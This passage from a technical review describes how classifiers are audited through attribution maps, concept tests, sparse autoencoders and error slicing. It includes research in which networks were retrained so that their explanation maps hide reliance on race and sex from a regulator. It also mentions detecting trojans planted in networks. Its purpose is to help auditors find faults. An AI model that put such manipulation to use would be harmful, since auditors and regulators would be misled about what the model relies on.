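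Averages avoid this problem. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures the average change in the map under small random noise. Other versions, summarised in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), compare the change in the map with the change in the embedding or the logits.

### Manipulated images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, adapted the search for adversarial examples so that it changes the map and leaves the label alone. If $D$ measures the difference between two maps, they looked for

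$$\max_r D\big(M(x),M(x+r)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad f(x+r)=f(x).$$

One choice of $D$ is how far the map's centre of mass moves. The program takes up to 300 small steps that increase $D$, then keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those the classifier still labels as it did the original.

They tested input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They changed each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. Even when the changes were random, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average. But random changes did not change the overall shape of the maps much, so a viewer might not have noticed. The deliberate changes had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the focus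 of all three maps to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate.

Lists of influential training images were also easy to manipulate. In a task with roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five after an attack.

### Manipulated networks

A developer can also change the network so that its maps mislead on every image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took trained ImageNet classifiers and trained them further to minimise

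$$\sum_i\ell(x^i,y^i;\theta)+\lambda P(\theta),$$

where the penalty $P$ is large when the maps differ from the ones the developer wants. In one version, the maps had to highlight the border of the image whatever it contained. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM, which scores the cells of a coarse grid in the last convolutional layer. Heo and colleagues chose the threshold for a successful manipulation themselves and applied it to 10,000 images that they had not used in training.

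| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Images with a manipulated map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed which pixels the networks rely on, in which case the new maps would be correct. They took a DenseNet-121 that they had trained to give low scores to the pixels that used to score highest, altered pixels in order of their scores, and watched the network's output. Altering pixels in the old map's order harmed the manipulated network about as much as the original network. Altering them in the new map's order did less harm than altering them in a random order, so the network was still using the old pixels and the new map was wrong.

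They give a practical example with a network that predicts people's income. Its original map gave high scores to race and sex. After further training, the map no longer did, although accuracy was essentially the same. A regulator who receives only the second network has no original map to compare with the new one.

A second attribution method sometimes reveals the manipulation. When Heo and colleagues manipulated ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps, only 0.8 per cent of its relevance-propagation maps met their threshold for successful manipulation. But when they manipulated the relevance-propagation maps, 42.1 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps met it. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. They got convincing false maps from it only by accepting a loss of about 10 per cent in top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

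### Randomised weights

Maps can also be too stable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the first layer in 17 steps. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a useful map should change. Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, however many layers were random.

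With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores stayed similar. But when the signs of the scores were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The outline persists because the method multiplies gradients by the image's difference from a baseline, so even a gradient of pure noise gives a noisy copy of the image.

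In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The networks' guided backpropagation and integrated gradients maps still highlighted the strokes of a handwritten digit, and a reader could easily mistake them for sensible explanations. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

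The choice of images may explain part of this. In a photograph of one bird, most of the visible detail is in the bird, so maps from very different networks can look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. A method that fails on single-object photographs may therefore still depend on the network. Knee X-rays, however, all have much the same layout, and in the 2022 experiments with planted shortcuts, guided backpropagation gave the most similar maps for sound and faulty networks.

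### What a jump in the map means

If a map changes suddenly, the attribution method may be poor, or it may be correctly describing a network whose gradient changes suddenly. Ghorbani and colleagues favour the second explanation for their own results. An input gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one exact image, and it is correct both before and after the attack. In the two-pixel example, a map that did not jump would be wrong because the gradient itself jumps.

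Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the right amount of stability depends on what the map is for. Someone debugging a network may want to see everything that affects the output, including background noise. Someone studying a disease needs the features that the network uses consistently in similar images, and may need a map that is more stable than the network. An auditor looking for blind spots is closer to the first case, so a correct map is useful even if it changes sharply between similar images.

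The usual measures do not separate the two causes. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) give an example in which adding noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel value changed the label of about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 changed 85 per cent. They propose comparing maps only between images that have the same label and similar logits for that label, and they train an image generator to produce such images. They ranked attribution methods on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three data sets. The new measure gave the same ranking for both networks, while the ranking from an older measure depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the older measure put integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one.

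A consistent ranking can still be wrong, and inputs with similar outputs can have different correct maps. In the two-pixel example, the score is 0.51 at both points, but the correct maps have nothing in common.

### Why smoothness is not enough

A program that produced the same map for every image would have a ratio of zero, the best possible, and would reveal nothing. Stability therefore has to be weighed together with fidelity, which is how well the map describes the network. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a common measure of its opposite, infidelity:

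$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(M(x)\cdot I-[F_k(x)-F_k(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the image, $M(x)\cdot I$ is the score change that the map predicts, and the inner bracket is the actual change.

Which map is more faithful depends on the size of the changes the auditor cares about. In the two-pixel example, suppose the auditor starts at (0.51, 0.50) and raises or lowers one pixel at a time. If each change is 0.005, the map (1, 0) predicts every result exactly, while a smoothed map of (0.5, 0.5) does not. If each change is 0.1, the smoothed map has about half the infidelity of (1, 0), because the second pixel now often matters too.

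Smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), averaging a map over nearby images makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity. But Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and the least faithful, and they ask whether there is a trade-off between the two. Their fidelity test replaces many pixels with baseline values, and the effect of each replacement depends on how far the pixel is from its baseline. SmoothGrad, unlike integrated gradients, does not take that distance into account, which could explain its low faithfulness without any trade-off.

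Combining stability and fidelity into one score does not solve the problem. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) uses a weighted "trust score" of this kind. With equal weights, a constant map would get half the maximum score for its stability alone.

### Comparing maps only when the label holds

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) applied five changes to about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes). The changes were a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, noise and JPEG compression. They compared the attribution maps of the original and changed images only if the network gave both images the same label, since maps of different predictions should differ. Without this filter, up to 99 per cent of the pairs would have involved a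 changed prediction.

That figure is weak evidence of how networks behave in normal use. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used four networks trained on ImageNet and did not train them further for the other two collections. For COCO they attached a new, untrained final layer, so its labels were close to arbitrary and could change easily. Their results for ImageNet are unclear because their figures are inconsistent. They report that 63.3 per cent of predictions there stayed the same on average, but the highest rates they report for the five changes, on any data set, average only 41 per cent.

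For the pairs that passed the filter, they measured visual similarity, agreement in pixel ranking, and overlap among the 100 highest scores. The table gives the results for ImageNet. GradientSHAP is similar to integrated gradients but samples points at random.

| Method | Visual similarity | Ranking | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
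| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The averages match only if the ranking column uses a scale on which 0.5 means no relationship. On that scale, the 0.603 for integrated gradients is a correlation of only about 0.21. Grad-CAM leads partly because its coarse 7-by-7 grid smooths out small changes, but that grid would also blur a small hospital tag.

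Geometric changes altered the maps more than photometric ones, with average similarity scores of 0.497 and 0.557. Hardly any shifted images kept their label, so this mainly compares rotation with noise. The scores also compare the maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second map back, so a perfect map that followed the object as it turned would score lower than a constant map.

The filter also removes cases where the label changes and the map does not. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues treat this as a separate fault, because someone looking at the map cannot tell that an adversarial example has succeeded. The unchanged map may still be correct if the same part of the image determines both labels. Both faults are rare under random noise, so the researchers estimate the probability of each in stages. If an event requires five steps, each with a probability of 0.1 given the ones before,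 its probability is 1 in 100,000, but estimating each step takes only a modest number of samples. No attribution method was the most robust against both faults. Networks with more stable labels tended to have more stable maps.

### New training data and spectral measures

An explanation may also change when the network is retrained on slightly different data. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) studied this in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, using tabular data rather than images. They examined global interpretations, which rank the features that matter most across a whole data set. For each method and data set, they trained on 100 random selections of the data and compared the top features. The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. On one DNA data set, one method's agreement score was above 0.9 and all the others were below 0.3. No method was the most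 stable on every data set.

Gan and colleagues also found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its interpretation. They had only about a dozen data sets for each task, so they could have missed a moderate association. As with maps, an unstable ranking is not necessarily wrong. If two columns contain nearly the same information, the model from one training run may use the first and the model from another may use the second, yet both may make the same predictions.

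In tests reported by Katende (2026) in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, measures based on the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input value, did not reliably show which maps to distrust. Across individual inputs, their correlation with the instability of the gradient map was weak and varied with the random seed, though Katende gives no coefficients. One of these measures, spectral entropy, is low when a few directions account for most of the network's sensitivity and high when many directions share it. The paper also compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without spectral regularisation, a training penalty that acts on properties of this kind. A measure of how much the maps change under small perturbations was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it, but the spectral entropy was almost the same (3.102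 with the penalty and 3.101 without it).

The weak correlation makes sense, because the Jacobian describes how steep the network's function is at a point, while a map's instability depends on how fast the steepness changes nearby. In the two-pixel example, the Jacobian has the same size and entropy on both sides of the jump. The example also contradicts a theorem in Katende's paper that bounds how fast a map can change in terms of the size of the Jacobian and similar quantities. These quantities are all finite for the two-pixel network, but its map can change by $\sqrt2$ over an arbitrarily small distance.

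### Checks before trusting a map

Before using a map of the arthritis network, an auditor should randomise the weights of the last few layers and compute the map again. If the tag is as bright in the new map, its brightness is not evidence about what the network learned.

The auditor should then add the kind of noise the scanner produces and keep only the copies that the classifier gives the same label and nearly the same confidence as the original. If an image was rotated, the auditor should rotate its map back before comparing it with the others. The auditor should also rerun LIME on the unchanged image, because its random sampling can produce a different map each time.

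None of these checks would expose a manipulated network, whose maps can be stable and respond to its weights. Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test, but Heo and colleagues could still manipulate its maps. They also found that altering the pixels revealed the manipulation, while adding noise to the weights did not. The auditor should therefore remove the region that the map highlights and check whether this affects the output more than removing random regions of the same size. The network may react to whatever fills the gap, so the auditor should try more than one filling.

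The same test helps when two nearly identical X-rays have different maps. If removing the tag changes the diagnosis for one X-ray but not the other, the maps correctly reflect a difference in how the network treats the two images, and the auditor has found an instability in the network itself.

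## Testing concepts and internal features

An attribution map scores pixels, so a person has to work out which property of the image a bright patch represents. In a concept test, the auditor first names a property, such as "hospital tag", and one test covers a whole class of images. Because an auditor may not think of the right concept, newer methods take concepts from long lists or learn them from the network.

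### Fitting a concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) developed the standard concept test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The auditor collects images that have the property being tested and a set of random images. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. A program records the embedding of each image at a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets. The concept vector $v$ has length 1 and points at right angles to the probe's flat boundary, towards the images with the property.

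Let $e$ be the embedding of image $x$, and let $h_k(e)$ be the score for label $k$ that the remaining layers compute from it. The sensitivity of label $k$ to the concept is

$$S_k(x)=\nabla h_k(e)\cdot v,$$

which is how fast the score rises as the embedding moves along $v$. If $X_k$ is the set of test images of class $k$, the TCAV score is the share of them with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k:S_k(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

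Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The X-rays with a tag are centred on (4, 5) and those without on (1, 1), and both groups spread equally in all directions. The line between the centres runs along (3, 4), so $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The table gives the gradient of the arthritis score for four X-rays of arthritic knees.

| X-ray | Gradient | Sensitivity to "tag" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
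| B | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign counts, so a class whose sensitivities were all tiny but positive would score 1. If the auditor chooses the last layer before the output, the remaining step is usually linear, so the gradient is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1.

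Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if the images for the "concept" are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector many times, typically 500, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer of an ImageNet classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and this check removed it.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV on networks whose reliance on captions could be checked separately. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and the proportion of wrong captions differed between networks. A network that relies on captions should become less accurate when they are missing. By this measure, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely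 matched these results. When 50 people judged from attribution maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the concept test gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network often graded grade 1 eyes as 2. An error count would also have shown this overgrading, but the concept test suggested a cause.

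### Accurate probes for the wrong property

A probe can separate the two sets of images without having learned the concept. Suppose the first number in the example measures the tag and the second measures the graininess that one hospital's scanner produces. If the tagged X-rays all come from that hospital, they are higher on both numbers, and the vector (0.6, 0.8) points more towards graininess than towards the tag. A network whose arthritis score depends only on graininess has a gradient of (0, 1) everywhere. Its sensitivity to "tag" is 0.8 for every X-ray and its TCAV score is 1, although the tag has no effect on its arthritis score. Repeating the fit with other random images would not reveal the mistake, because the results would be as consistent as if the probe had learned the tag.

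Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how common this is. They trained a probe on a ResNet-50 for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then collected images without the object that the first probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to separate those from other images without it. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, yet it detected the object in new images with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the first probe and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes' vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

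The second probe may have learned part of the concept as well as its surroundings. An image it wrongly flagged as a horse could show a cow, which shares many visible features with a horse. But pictures that the researchers generated to match the vectors support their explanation. The vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the vector for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because they tend to show sky.

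Such a vector may still partly capture the concept. The "dog" vector raised the scores of ImageNet's dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time and those of most other classes about half the time. At several late layers, however, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found no clear rise for dogs, so an auditor who tested only one of those layers could have concluded that the network did not use the concept. Vectors fitted with outlines of the object, or with the same weights at every position in the image, matched the concept better. A simpler precaution for a hospital tag is to paste it onto half of a set of X-rays from one hospital, so that the tagged and untagged images differ in little else.

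### Words instead of example images

Collecting images for each concept takes time, especially when a doctor has to label them. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, replace the images with words. They use a caption-trained model such as CLIP, which gives an image and its description similar embeddings. A program learns a linear map $A$ from CLIP's embeddings to those of the network under test by comparing the two embeddings of the same images. It also learns a map in the other direction and penalises both maps if an embedding changes on a round trip. The second map lets the training include text, for which the tested network has no embedding of its own. If $t_c$ is CLIP's embedding of a phrase, the concept vector is

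$$v_c=A\,t_c .$$

The gradient at the last layer is the same for every image, so the auditor can test thousands of phrases without more images.

Nicolson and colleagues planted a shortcut in a public collection of chest X-rays. They removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by their effect on the network's score for a collapsed lung. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 referred to devices and only 2 described the collapsed lung itself. For a network trained on the full data, the counts were 13 and 28.

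An auditor with only the biased network would probably have noticed that the list was almost entirely tubes, even without suspecting them beforehand. The ordinary network's figure of 13 is harder to interpret, because that network may also rely on devices to some extent, or the linear map may be inaccurate. The method also came third in a competition to find trojans, which are faults deliberately trained into a network.

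The sentences included the shortcut because radiologists write about tubes. A list drawn from their reports could easily omit the tag in the corner of the image, which they rarely mention. Adebayo and colleagues had the same problem when they tested only anatomical concepts.

### Networks that predict concepts first

The network under test may not represent the auditor's concept clearly at all. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by building the concepts into the network. One of its layers has exactly one number for each named concept. The first part of the network, $g$, predicts the concepts from the image, and the second part, $h$, predicts the label from those numbers alone. Joint training minimises

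$$\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(h(g(x^i)),y^i\big)+\lambda\sum_j\ell_j\big(g_j(x^i),c^i_j\big)\Big],$$

where $c^i_j$ is the true value of concept $j$ in image $i$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the label. Developers can also train $g$ first and then $h$ on its predictions, or train $h$ separately on the true concepts.

For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten properties that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, as concepts. The joint network's typical error was 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the standard network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts, the joint network mislabelled 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the standard network. In both tasks, probes on the standard network predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck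 did.

A user can correct a concept and see how the label changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values, the error on knee X-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting a concept tests its effect on the label more directly than a TCAV score does, because the label depends on the image only through the concept layer.

The bottleneck also made the network rely less on a planted shortcut. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard network mislabelled 62.7 per cent of the test images and the joint bottleneck network 48.2 per cent. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears with many backgrounds, and the background predicts it less well than it predicts the species. But 48.2 per cent is still very high, and the network got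 about 7 per cent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3 per cent on the original photographs. The network still used the background to predict the attributes, even though the background was not on the list of concepts.

The concept values may also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. A "bone spur" value of 0.62 rather than 0.58 could encode the presence of a hospital tag. When Koh and colleagues substituted the true values in a knee network trained with too little weight on the concepts, its error rose slightly, so its own values did not exactly represent the named concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty on surplus information, and accuracy then rises steadily as testers correct more concepts. Networks that pass on only a yes or no for each concept leak little, but they start with much lower accuracy.

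### Error groups from predicted concepts

If the label depends only on the predicted concepts, every wrong label comes either from a wrong concept or from the step that combines them. *CB-SLICE* uses this to group a bottleneck network's mistakes. It takes the validation images with wrong labels and first looks for the concepts most likely to be responsible. For each image and concept $i$, it computes

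$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ is the network's set of label probabilities, and $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ is the set it gives when the program switches the concept off. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets differ. If $\hat c_i=0.7$, the program gives the change from switching the concept off a weight of 0.3 and the change from switching it on a weight of 0.7. It averages $T_i$ over the mistakes in each class and keeps the concepts with the highest values.

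The formula does not use the concept's true value. The score is high when the network is uncertain about a concept and the concept affects the label, so a concept that the network confidently gets wrong scores close to zero. Such a concept would pass this step only if the network was less sure of it in other mistakes.

The second step uses a Gaussian mixture model to group the mistakes by their values for the selected concepts. Two extra terms in the loss favour clusters whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. An image of a small bird that the network predicts to be medium-sized should therefore be grouped with others that have the same error. In the third step, the program switches each concept on and off and measures how much an image's cluster membership changes. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords. The program ranks slices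 higher if their members are similar and have the same wrong label, and lower if they are very small.

The user can then compare the keywords with the true concepts. If the network got a keyword wrong, the fault lies in how it recognises that concept. In one slice, the network wrongly predicted "medium size" for land birds and labelled them water birds. About 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background was a known shortcut, but it was not enough to cause the error, since the network correctly classified roughly 80 per cent of land birds shown against water.

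If every keyword is correct, the second part of the network has probably seen too few examples of the combination. In one test, where a network learned to add two handwritten digits, the researchers coloured red 90 per cent of the training images that showed two 1s. The network recognised both digits in the uncoloured images but often gave the wrong sum. Another network, which classified faces as male or female, failed on men with blond hair and without a big nose. Only about 1.5 per cent of the male faces had this combination, compared with 22 per cent of the female ones. More pictures of blond men might help with such a fault, but more pictures of noses would not do much.

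The table compares *CB-SLICE* with Domino on jointly trained bottleneck networks. Domino is an established method that groups inputs by their CLIP embeddings. The program matches each known error group to the slice that fits it best. "Top ten" is the share of the slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known group, and "whole slice" is the share of all its images that do.

| Data | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
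|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Faces | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Sums of digits | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

*CB-SLICE* forms its slices only from mistakes, which probably accounts for part of its lead. Its concepts also included the shortcuts it was meant to find, because the researchers added the background to the list of bird attributes and "red" to the list of digits. The results show that the method can pick the right concept from a list of up to a hundred or so, but not how it performs when the list omits the shortcut. The paper acknowledges that performance may degrade when concepts are incomplete or noisy. An auditor with an ordinary network would also have to train a bottleneck version first, and that version's faults might differ from the original's.

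### Features that nobody has named

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of concept vectors without labels or names. It is a small network trained to compress and rebuild the embeddings of another network. From an embedding $e$ it computes

$$a=\max(0,\,We+b),\qquad \hat e=Va+b',$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i .$$

There are more features $a_i$ than numbers in the embedding, but the second term keeps most of them at zero for any one input. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest features. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the embedding, like a concept vector. A person then looks at the inputs for which a feature is strongest and tries to name the feature.

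Thousands of features are too many to inspect, so the tools rank them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 6,144 features, of which 8 can be active at once. Its software ranks the features by measures such as the classifier's errors on the texts that activate them. A feature that is active mostly in misclassified texts is a candidate blind spot, which users can find without having to name it in advance.

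There is good evidence that some features match things people recognise. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders recovered known categories of objects from a vision model better than older methods such as k-means clustering on almost all measures. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found that some features in a classifier responded to recognisable parts of aircraft, while others responded to several unrelated things.

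There is less evidence that these methods expose faults. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used an autoencoder to identify spurious concepts automatically in a chest X-ray classifier. They then trained the network to rely on those concepts less, which raised its worst-group accuracy as high as it could go. However, the data contained a shortcut deliberately tied to the label, so this is another case of finding a planted fault.

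The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how many it allows to be active at once, a setting researchers have often treated as a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial embeddings from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that allowed 11 active features recovered all 50 correctly. When the limit was 18, some of the learned features were mixtures of the known ones, and when it was 5, all of them were.

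Training favours these mixtures. With 5 active features, the autoencoder's mixed features rebuilt the embeddings with an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features. If two properties often occur together, the autoencoder can save space by including some of one in the feature for the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from tests on a language model that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active features. They suggest choosing the number at which the features' directions overlap least, which was the correct number in the artificial data.

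This is a serious problem for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut by definition occurs together with the label. An autoencoder with too few active features might merge the hospital tag and signs of arthritis into one feature. A person who saw arthritic knees among that feature's strongest examples could then mistake it for a legitimate one.

### Predicting failed tumour outlines

Features can also help predict errors on individual images. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, studied segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to a tumour instead of giving the whole image one label. They counted the network's outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the experts' outline.

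They trained autoencoders on six layers of the network, with 1,536 features per layer, and then trained a set of decision trees on all the features to predict failure. When an outline failed, fewer features were active and their activity was weaker. On 158 prostate scans from a collection that neither network had seen, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.736. Measures based on the network's confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

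The comparison gives the new detector an advantage, since Ma and colleagues trained it on labelled failures and did not train the confidence measures. They also do not report a detector trained directly on the embeddings, so the autoencoders may not have been necessary. Two radiologists agreed with every feature name they saw, but the researchers had first selected features that overlapped well with known anatomy. Some of the features that best predicted failure had no meaning a person could recognise. Such a feature can warn a doctor about a scan, but it does not describe the group of scans on which the network fails.

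A feature that accompanies failures may not cause them. For example, a faint tumour might activate few features and also be hard to outline, without the first causing the second. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest testing for causation in future work.

### Finding shortcuts in text and testing them by editing

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for causes by changing the input. Their main example is a classifier that receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A network trained on this data may or may not use that association.

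A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.

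For the patterns that remain, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$, the effect of an edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ is

$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x).$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses if this probability falls, on average, by a clear and statistically significant amount.

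BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine of the ten patterns that reached the final test. RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly trained network, relied on six. Three training runs of each network gave the same results. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. Neither network relied on it, although a search of the training data alone would have ranked it as a serious danger.

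On film reviews, the final test rejected all 13 of the patterns it could examine. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as correct, because words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. But the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so other words presumably still expressed it. The probability would then hardly change even if the classifier relied heavily on words like "wonderful".

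In sentence pairs, the method found patterns that researchers already knew well, such as negation and words shared between the sentences. The language model that proposed these patterns may have been trained on text about them, so this is weak evidence that the method can discover an unknown fault. Toxic comments are a somewhat better test. Without access to the demographic labels, the method found patterns for six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, while a simple search for words associated with toxicity returned only insults.

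Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns as group labels to retrain BERT's last layer. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, about the same as an earlier result with hand-labelled groups (70.1 per cent). But with another retraining method, the groups based on insults worked better (69.3 per cent compared with 66.0).

In a check of 100 accepted edits, only 94 had kept the correct label. When several patterns occur in one text, the program usually removes them together, so $\Delta p$ may overstate the effect of each. The method cannot find a shortcut that no short piece of code can express, such as a topic or a writing style. It also depends on the language model to propose each shortcut, and in the toxic comments it missed two groups, "male" and "female".

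## Grouping a classifier's errors into slices

A concept test can only examine concepts that a person or a program has proposed. Error-grouping methods instead start from the classifier's mistakes and gather similar, often misclassified images into slices for a person to interpret. If the arthritis network fails on knees with metal screws, an auditor who had never thought of screws might still notice them in a slice full of such X-rays.

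### The general method

These methods need a trained classifier and a set of held-out labelled images. A program then takes four steps:

1. It computes an embedding of each image, using either the classifier itself or another network.
2. It may compress the embedding to fewer numbers, because groups are usually easier to find in fewer dimensions.
3. It groups the images, taking into account the classifier's errors as well as the embeddings.
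4. It ranks the groups and returns the worst ones as slices.

The third step is the hardest because ordinary clustering groups similar images together whether or not the classifier gets them right. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the classifier's loss on each image to the embedding often fails to fix this, probably because one number has little influence among hundreds of others.

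### Domino's mixture model

Domino assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that the group affects the embedding, the correct label and the classifier's output. In group $j$, the embeddings follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. The correct label is $y$ with probability $p_j(y)$, and the classifier outputs $\hat y$ with probability $q_j(\hat y)$. Within a group, Domino treats the embedding, label and output as independent. If $\pi_j$ is the share of images in group $j$ and $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, the program looks for the settings that maximise

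$$\sum_i\log\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,\big[p_j(y_i)\,q_j(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

The program does this by expectation–maximisation. It starts with a guess at the settings and computes how likely each image is to belong to each group. It then recalculates every group's mean, spread and probabilities from the images, weighted by those likelihoods, and repeats both steps until the total stops rising.

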